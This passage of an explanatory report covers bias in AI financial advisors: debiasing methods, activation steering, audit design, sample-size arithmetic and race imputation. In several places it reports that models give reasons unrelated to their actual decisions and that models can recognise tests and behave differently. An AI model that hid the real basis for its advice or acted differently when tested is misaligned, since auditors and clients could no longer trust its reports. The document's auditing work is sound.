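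Another weakness of preference training is that a grader who sees one client at a time can't compare the answer Laura got with the one Daniel got. Demir and colleagues make this criticism of earlier preference-based methods for reducing bias, including *BiasGRPO* (2026), which uses a reward model trained to detect bias. A developer could avoid the problem by showing the grader both clients' answers together. Nobody yet knows how much this would reduce accuracy, or whether it would still work in realistic conversations about money.

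A model may learn more if it also sees why an answer is right. The closest evidence is *DART*, in which Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a question called for recognising a group difference. A larger model received each question with its correct answer and wrote two to four sentences explaining the answer. The smaller model then trained on 4,800 of these explanations.

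Before training, Llama 3 8B classified the difference as relevant in 89% of the questions, though it was relevant in only half, a lopsided result much like those of the first stages in the two-stage method. Training on correct answers alone raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 52.4%, and adding explanations and a later repair step raised it to 68.8%. Nearly all the gain came from questions that called for equal treatment, where accuracy rose from 11% to 73%. Accuracy on the others barely changed. Part of the improvement came from the trained model always giving a usable answer, which the original had often failed to do.

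Pan and colleagues also found that the trained model's explanations had become more harmful in 435 of 1,624 test cases. When asked whether a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics for a job in religious education, the model correctly answered yes but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. An advisor could make the same kind of mistake by correctly shortening Laura's time horizon and then telling her that ill people can't handle investments.

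In the repair step, the researchers had the larger model rewrite the harmful explanations and trained on the new versions, which cut the number of harmful explanations to 119. The explanations chosen for rewriting came from the test questions, however, so the 119 partly reflects performance on questions the model had already seen. The gain in accuracy is more reliable because the model had reached 68.2% before the repair.

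When the method was also tested beyond multiple-choice questions, on 280 open-ended queries about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of appropriate answers rose from 40% to 78% and refusals fell from 34% to 3%. None of the queries concerned finance. The explanations justified particular answers, so the experiment doesn't directly show that teaching a model the reasons behind general principles would help it with new cases.

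### Removing a trait inside the model

A model can also give a good reason that played no part in its answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either trait, so the researchers tried to remove the influence of these traits from inside the model.

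As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and the difference between the averages gave a direction that represents sex. When the model later read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length one), and b is the midpoint. The term v · u measures how far the activations lean towards one sex. Suppose texts about men average 6 on this scale and texts about women average 2, so b is 4. If Laura's message scores 2.5 and Daniel's scores 5.5, the formula moves both scores to 4 and leaves the rest of their activations the same.

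This worked well in fairly realistic hiring tests. Anti-bias prompts had kept gaps in interview rates small when the models saw only simple information, but the gaps reached 12 percentage points once the researchers added details such as the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps favoured Black and female candidates. Shifting the activations reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points, even when the only hint of race was the candidate's college. It also lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

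*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that a related method cut racial bias in simulated university admissions by 37% to 57% in Gemma and 32% in Llama, but that the representations of race it relied on did not carry over well to other settings. The evidence in finance comes from lending. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that adjusting a model's activations significantly reduced discrimination in credit decisions, and warns that prompts might only hide the bias.

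Removal suits hiring and lending, because race and sex should hardly ever affect those decisions. But an advisor that couldn't represent religion would struggle to help a client who avoids interest for religious reasons, and one that couldn't represent sex might not mention that an annuity from a woman's employer could pay her more than one she buys herself. Karvonen and Marks aimed to neutralise a trait's effect on decisions without erasing the concept entirely, but they didn't test tasks where the trait ought to matter. A firm could perhaps switch the adjustment on only while the advisor decides how much of a portfolio to put in equities. To do that, the firm would need access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to customers.

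### A combined objective

A developer could combine the training methods by minimising a single quantity, or loss:

L = L_help + αL_same + βL_change + γL_principle + δL_reason

- **L_help** is the ordinary training loss, which is lower when answers are more accurate and useful.
- **L_same** is the average squared gap between the equity shares recommended to two clients who differ only in an irrelevant trait.
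- **L_change** applies when a relevant fact differs, and is the average squared gap between the change the model makes and the change it should make.
- **L_principle** is lower when the model favours answers that fit the written principles.
- **L_reason** is lower when the model gives sound reasons for treating clients alike or differently.

The Greek letters set how much each term counts. The loss doesn't include removing a trait's representation, because the firm does that while the model is running.

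Suppose the right equity share is 80% for Daniel and for Laura while she is healthy, and 30% for Laura once she is ill. One model recommends 75% in all three cases. Its L_same is zero, but its recommendation should fall by 50 points when Laura becomes ill and doesn't change, so its L_change is 50², or 2,500. Another model recommends 80% to Daniel, 70% to Laura while she is healthy and 20% once she is ill. Its L_same is 10², or 100, and its L_change is zero. Training on L_same alone would favour the first model, even though it recommends 75% to Laura when she is ill and should have 30%. Training on both terms with equal weights would favour the second model, and would still push it to close the 10-point gap between Daniel and Laura while she is healthy.

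As the savings example shows, a developer would have to compare the equity share and also use a reward model or a grader to compare the rest of the advice. Nobody has tested the full objective. The mixed training by Demir and colleagues comes closest, but it includes only versions of the first two terms. Developers would also need separate tests after training to find out whether the result holds for real clients.

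The formula also doesn't determine which pairs belong under which term. Demir and colleagues regard their own labels as contestable and plan to release the pairs without their scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting those judgments as settled. A financial developer would also have to decide how to classify a man and a woman who both ask how fast they can spend their savings. Classifying the pair under L_same would train the model to plan for the same late age for both, while L_change would train it to tell the woman to spend less.

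## Auditing an AI advisor

A model that did well in training can still treat clients unfairly once a firm adds its own instructions, stored memories and account data. The firm therefore has to test the advisor in the form its clients will use, and again whenever the model or the instructions change. A full audit starts with invented clients, whose facts the auditor controls, and then moves on to real ones.

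### Changing only a protected trait

The auditor writes a request from Daniel, copies it, and changes "man" to "woman" in the copy. The auditor submits each version in a new conversation so that neither can affect the advisor's answer to the other. The auditor then repeats the test with many other clients, including some who state their risk tolerance and some who don't, because models seem to rely more on sex when they have less information about the client.

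The auditor should compare four parts of each answer:

- Allocation: the equity share, the amount to save and the size of the emergency fund.
- Products: which funds the advisor names, what they charge, and whether it suggests single stocks.
- Warnings: which risks and opportunities it mentions, such as an employer's matching contributions.
- Tone: how much it encourages the client, and how simply it explains things.

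Even the recommended amounts can require interpretation, because an advisor may write "mostly stocks" without giving a percentage. Converting the text into amounts also adds some noise. When Choukhmane and colleagues had a model convert the same text five times, the equity share typically had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

Wording is harder to compare. Mahajan scored how many distinctive words two answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pairs of answers to men and women averaged 0.44. Because a model rarely writes the same answer twice, the auditor needs to compare that figure with the score for two answers to an identical request. If that score is 0.45, the client's sex has hardly affected the wording, but if it is 0.80, the effect is large. A checklist is often more useful than a similarity score. Graders who don't know which client got which answer can record whether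 each answer mentions fees, the employer's match or the chance of a crash.

Mahajan also included profiles that left out a trait. If an advisor recommends 75% in stocks to men, 70% to women and 75% to clients whose sex isn't stated, it treats men as the default, but this doesn't show that 75% is right.

### Changing a fact that matters

An advisor that recommends 60% in stocks to everyone passes every allocation test described so far. The auditor therefore needs a second set of pairs, in which a relevant fact changes and the advice should change too. For each pair, someone must decide the right response before seeing the advisor's answers, using Merton's formula or a qualified planner's judgment. The table gives examples of both kinds of pair.

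| What changes in the request | Right response | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| "Man" becomes "woman", with risk tolerance stated | Same advice | Fewer stocks for the woman |
| 27 years of work left become 3 | Far fewer stocks | Little or no change |
| Age 35 becomes 62, but a pension covers all spending and the money is for relatives in 25 years | Same equity share | Fewer stocks at 62 |
| SSDI becomes SSI | A warning about the $2,000 asset limit | An ordinary savings account for a $15,000 inheritance |
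| The surname Clark becomes Khan | Same list of funds | Only sharia-compliant funds for Khan |
| The client adds that her faith forbids interest | No ordinary bonds | A standard target-date fund |

The size of the change matters as well as its direction, so an advisor that lowers Laura's equity share by only 5 points when she becomes ill still fails. Sometimes the advisor should respond with a question. If a client asks for an equity share without mentioning risk, the auditor should record whether the advisor asks about risk, and whether it asks men and women equally often.

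The firm should report the two sets of results separately, as with DiffAware and CtxtAware, because a combined score could hide a complete failure on one set.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a few pairs can't reveal a small gap. The number of pairs needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × variance / gap²

The gap is the smallest average difference the auditor wants to detect. The variance is the squared standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size if one exists.

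Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the variance is 100. To detect the 1.8-point gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, an auditor needs 784 / 3.24, or about 242 pairs. Detecting a 0.5-point gap requires 784 / 0.25, or 3,136 pairs.

Ten points is a realistic standard deviation for the difference between two answers. When the same request is repeated, GPT-5.2's equity shares typically have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so chance alone gives the difference between two answers a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. The remaining variation could come from the trait mattering more for some clients than for others.

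Adding new clients is usually better than asking about the same ones repeatedly. In this example, chance accounts for about 84.5 of the variance of 100, and differences between clients account for 15.5. If the auditor averages five answers to each request, the variance from chance falls to 16.9, but the variance from client differences doesn't change. The auditor then needs 79 pairs of clients instead of 242, but 395 pairs of answers instead of 242. Repeats are still useful for checking whether a client would get the same advice tomorrow.

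An audit that makes many comparisons also produces false alarms. If it checks 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fair advisor will fail at least one check about 64% of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20, so that each check has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. This raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 1.8-point gap from 242 to about 460.

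An audit can miss a real gap. With 242 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.3 points either way, so if the measured gap is 0.8 points, the true gap could be 2.1 points or zero. The firm should decide before the audit how large a gap it would tolerate, then test enough pairs to rule out a larger one.

### A study that changed its answer

The May 2026 preprint of the Bond University study *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* reported one recommendation per profile from each of three models, 3,000 in all, and found no effect of sex or ethnicity. For the version published in June, Agliata and Hasso added four more runs per profile, with the same model versions, prompts and settings, and found that the client's sex affected Claude's advice and that ethnicity affected Gemini's. A reader who saw only the preprint could have concluded that all three models were neutral.

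The new findings may be less certain than they look. In the June version of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, each model gave the same answer all five times for 83% to 92% of profiles, so the extra runs added much less information than 4,000 new clients would have. Agliata and Hasso describe adjusting for repeated profiles when they compare the models with one another, but their tests of each model on its own appear to count the five answers as independent, which would overstate the evidence. The men and women in the study were also different invented clients. Sending each profile under both a man's and a woman's name would have allowed a direct comparison.

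GPT's estimated odds of choosing a riskier portfolio were 1.1 times as high for women as for men, with a margin of error from 0.83 to 1.48. Claude's figure of 1.44 falls within that range, so the study doesn't rule out that GPT leans towards riskier portfolios for women as much as Claude does. Agliata and Hasso report the smallest effects they could reliably have detected, as every audit should.

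### What invented clients leave out

Real clients don't describe themselves in a list of nine facts. Agliata and Hasso suggest making the test more realistic by withholding one financial fact at a time, replacing the list with a short biography, or asking for an exact equity share instead of a choice among three portfolios. Withholding facts is particularly useful because it shows which missing fact leads the advisor to rely on sex or race.

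A firm can go further by testing requests that real people wrote. It can use past conversations with clients' permission, or pay people to write new requests, as Choukhmane and colleagues did. By randomly adding labels that state the client's sex, the firm can separate the effect of stated sex from the effect of what people write. According to Stanford GSB's summary of that research, women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", while men more often used "portfolio", "strategy" and "crypto". An auditor could rewrite a woman's request in the vocabulary men tend to use, keeping every financial fact the same. If the advisor then recommends a higher equity share, it is responding to writing style.

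Someone has to check such rewrites. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write altered versions of loan, job and university applications. Their quality check rejected 42% of the proposed changes, mostly because they would also have altered something else. A rewrite that turns "I worry about my family's grocery bill" into "I want a portfolio strategy" changes how the client speaks, but it also removes a money problem.

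An auditor who checks only single answers will also miss effects that build up over many years, such as the $60,000 gap in the lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues. In that simulation, GPT-5.2 also advised men to rebalance their portfolios more actively, which the first recommendation alone would not reveal. But each request in the simulation started afresh, and an advisor with memory might repeat or reinforce an early mistake. The firm should therefore run some tests over a series of conversations with memory switched on.

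Auditors need to test combinations of traits as well as each trait separately. Suppose an advisor recommends 70% in stocks to white men and Black women, but 68% to white women and Black men. If the four groups are equally large, the average is 69% for men, for women, for Black clients and for white clients. An auditor who tested sex and race separately would find no gap in either, although the advisor treats white women worse than white men and Black women better than Black men.

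An auditor needs more data to find gaps that depend on a combination of traits. Detecting a 1.8-point difference between the sex gap among Black clients and the sex gap among white clients takes about 484 pairs in each group, or four times as many as for a simple gap. Mahajan combined sex with caste, age, education, employment and residence, producing 7,020 profiles. No firm can test every combination this thoroughly, so it should start with those it has reason to worry about and list the ones it hasn't tested.

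### Monitoring clients whose race is unknown

Once the advisor is in use, the firm can compare the advice that real clients in similar circumstances receive, the fees they pay, and how often they have to sell at a loss. Most firms know their clients' ages and often their sex, but few know their race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US creditors generally aren't allowed to collect it, except for mortgages. A firm that only advises on investments isn't a creditor and can ask clients to volunteer their race, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

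The usual alternative is to estimate race from a client's name and address. For each race, the standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), multiplies the share of people with the client's surname who are of that race by the share of all people of that race who live in her area. Suppose 40% of people with her surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans live in her area. The products are 2 and 0.6, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 2 / (2 + 0.6), or 77%.

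Sam Khan's advisor made this kind of guess, and the firm must keep the results away from the advisor. In an audit, the guesses affect only the averages for large groups, but those averages can also be wrong. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassified 15.1% of Florida voters, and cites research by Greenwald and colleagues in which such errors biased measured gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. *STRATA* proposes a method meant to reduce these errors.

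Xin and colleagues show why classification errors often make a gap look smaller. Suppose an advisor recommends 70% in stocks to white clients and 68% to Black clients in the same position. If 20% of the clients classed as Black are really white, and 5% of those classed as white are really Black, the average recommendation is 68.4% for clients classed as Black and 69.9% for those classed as white. The measured gap is 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.

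Errors in estimated race can also exaggerate a gap, because they aren't random. BISG often classes Black people in affluent areas as white. If those clients have more savings and are therefore advised to hold more stocks, leaving them out makes the advice given to Black clients look more cautious than it is. Controlling for savings helps, but Xin and colleagues found that in North Carolina car insurance data, errors in estimated race were still related to prices after such adjustments.

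The method can also misclassify women who change their surnames when they marry. If a white woman takes her husband's surname, Nguyen, the method may classify her as Asian, while her husband's classification doesn't change. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) explains that these errors don't average out if such women differ from others in the outcome being measured.

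A statistical correction called BIRDiE uses the probabilities instead of assigning each client to one race. It assumes that a client's surname has no further connection with the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. That is plausible for many outcomes, but not when the advisor reads clients' names. If the advisor offers Sam different funds because his surname is Khan, the surname affects the outcome directly, so the correction can fail in the case the auditor is looking for.

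Outside the United States, firms often can't use BISG because it needs a table showing the racial make-up of people with each surname. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that works from lists of names typical of each group. BISG also commonly uses only six broad categories, which researchers cited in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) consider too few to reveal some disadvantaged groups. A firm should treat these estimates as a reason to investigate further, and check them against a sample of clients who have stated their own race.

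### Searching for a fairer version

If an audit finds a gap, the firm needs a better advisor. US lenders have long dealt with a similar problem by looking for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that do the job about as well with less harm to a protected group. These alternatives often exist because models with the same overall accuracy can make mistakes about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that one exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that businesses should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) also concludes that making a model fairer doesn't always reduce its accuracy.

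Many searches adjust a single type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types as well. For an AI advisor, this means trying models from several companies in addition to changing the instructions, the questions it asks and the data it sees. Suppose a firm tests four versions and gets these results:

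| Version | Average error in equity share | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Current advisor | 9 points | 1.8 points |
| Current advisor, told to ignore sex | 9 points | 1.5 points |
| Advisor that first asks about risk and retirement plans | 5 points | 0.4 points |
| 60% in stocks for everyone | 16 points | 0 points |

The third version is the best, even though the fourth has no gap. The firm should also compare the average error for each group, since an advisor can make mistakes about women more often than about men without giving women fewer stocks on average.

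The firm then has to test the version with the smallest gap on new clients, because that gap may be small by luck. With 242 pairs, each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.64 points. If a firm tried 20 versions that all had a true gap of 1.8 points, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 0.6 points.

Lenders' experience suggests that auditing an AI advisor takes more than technical methods. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Lenders often sort the facts a model could use into green, yellow and red lists, and do the most testing on the models that affect customers most directly. But their methods of testing and searching for alternative models varied widely,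 and the results often depended on competing business goals and worries about the law.

An advisory firm faces the same pressures as a lender, since a fairer version of its AI advisor may cost more to run or sell fewer of the firm's own funds. Black and colleagues found that regular inspections by government examiners, who can look for discrimination without waiting for a complaint, had done most to keep lenders working to reduce it. A firm that searches for fairer versions voluntarily needs someone with the authority to choose one even if it earns less.

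### Whether to believe the advisor's reasons

An audit would be much cheaper if the auditor could simply read the advisor's explanations. Recent experiments suggest that this would miss a lot. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for biases that seven models acted on without mentioning:

1. A language model read sample applications and proposed facts that might influence a decision, such as an applicant's religion or writing style.
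2. It wrote two versions of each application that differed in that fact.
3. The model under test decided on both versions and explained its reasoning.
4. The researchers checked whether the decisions changed more often in one direction than the other.
5. They set aside any fact that the model gave as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs where its decision had changed.

When Claude Sonnet 4 decided on loans, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high for one applicant and acceptable for the other. Two Gemma models favoured, by 3 to 5 points, applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. A client who writes to an advisor in slang could be affected in the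 same way.

Every unmentioned effect of sex or race in the main tests favoured women or minorities, so an auditor who looked only for bias against those groups would have missed them. The method can also miss biases. It detected 85% of the secret biases that researchers planted in a model, and it can find only biases that a person or a model has proposed. The models tested are well behind today's best, and they made decisions to approve or reject rather than giving advice.

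Many newer models write out private reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might be more candid than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had swayed one of 12 openly available models. In 55.4% of them, the private reasoning and the visible answer differed in how they treated the hint. The rate ranged from about 20% to 95% across models. An auditor should read the private reasoning if the developer makes it available, since the answer shown to the client may leave out something important.

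Even a model's private reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it decided. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models, and in most cases the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of this research, describes models that make a mistake in their written steps, correct it without writing down the correction, and reach the right answer. Explanations can themselves be unfair. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their quality varied with the demographic group of the person concerned.

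The reasons an advisor gives are still useful because an auditor can test them. If the advisor tells Laura to hold fewer stocks because she will need the money in three years, the auditor can change three years to thirty and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the reason was false or at least incomplete. A reason such as "women usually prefer safety" is strong evidence of a problem, but a sensible reason is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

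### Testing more than the law requires

In 2026, the nonprofit testing organisation Consumer Reports published a standard for AI financial products with nine principles, including loyalty to the customer, privacy and fairness. Consumer Reports' *Fairness and Nondiscrimination* sets out the criteria for the last of these. A company should:

- test recommendations on invented people whose relevant finances are the same, and check differences for statistical significance
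- keep its language consistent across groups, and give them the same encouragement, warnings and discouragement
- test for proxies and document how it prevents their use
- assess bias, privacy and harm to users regularly, and publish the main findings and what it did about them
- choose less discriminatory alternatives when fairness conflicts with business goals
- keep complete, tamper-resistant records of the data, model version and reasons behind each decision

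These criteria cover more than most published audits, especially on warnings and tone. But they don't set a sample size or a maximum acceptable gap, so a company could pass the significance test by using too few invented people. They also don't require evidence that relevant facts change the advice. Read literally, the rule on consistent language might count against an advisor that explained ABLE accounts only to disabled clients. A firm that adopts the standard should add the second set of pairs.

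Consumer Reports wants companies to test their AI systems for discrimination even if the law doesn't require it. It argues mainly that intent is hard to prove when an AI system discriminates, so people need evidence about outcomes. That need became more pressing once Regulation B no longer covered disparate impact. Consumer Reports adds that a company that hasn't tested can't know whether it discriminates, and so can't claim that it doesn't discriminate intentionally. This goes too far as a legal argument, because the person suing usually has to prove intent. A simpler reason to test an AI advisor is that if clients like Daniel and Laura get different advice, at least one of them is getting the wrong advice.

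One objection to auditing is its cost. At five cents per answer, 3,136 pairs would cost only about $314. Mahajan paid for an audit of 31,734 answers herself, although to stay within her budget she left most ages out of part of it. People's time costs more, because someone has to decide the right answers, read the warnings and repeat the work after each update. A small firm could share test cases with others, and Consumer Reports has published its evaluation procedures for anyone to use.

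The more serious objection is that testing creates evidence against the firm. Consumer Reports acknowledges that a company that finds a proxy and does nothing about it has documented knowledge that would strengthen a claim of intentional discrimination. Publishing the findings increases that risk. A firm that doesn't test avoids the risk, but its clients may continue to receive discriminatory advice. Lawmakers could change this incentive by giving some legal protection to firms that test and promptly fix what they find. Without that protection, a firm should decide who will fix problems, and how quickly, before it starts testing.

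Privacy is a problem mainly in the later stages of an audit, when auditors move from invented clients to real ones. Monitoring real clients may require data on their race, their conversations and years of their results. Consumer Reports' principles conflict here, because companies are supposed to use only the data they need but also keep full records of each decision. A firm can reduce the conflict by storing clients' race separately, letting only auditors use it, and reporting only group averages.

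It also matters who does the testing. In *Test AI, Against What?*, Hand points out that banks, their suppliers and their auditors all test systems with the company's knowledge, and that language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. She also notes that the guidance on model risk that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 leaves out generative AI. Consumer Reports, where she works, buys the cars it tests anonymously, and it tests financial apps by opening ordinary accounts and moving small sums through them. This method works well for finding out whether an advisor recommends expensive funds or leaves out an important warning. But an outside tester would struggle to open the 484 accounts needed to detect a 1.8-point gap between men and women, so the firm itself, or a regulator with access to its system, has to look for the smaller differences.
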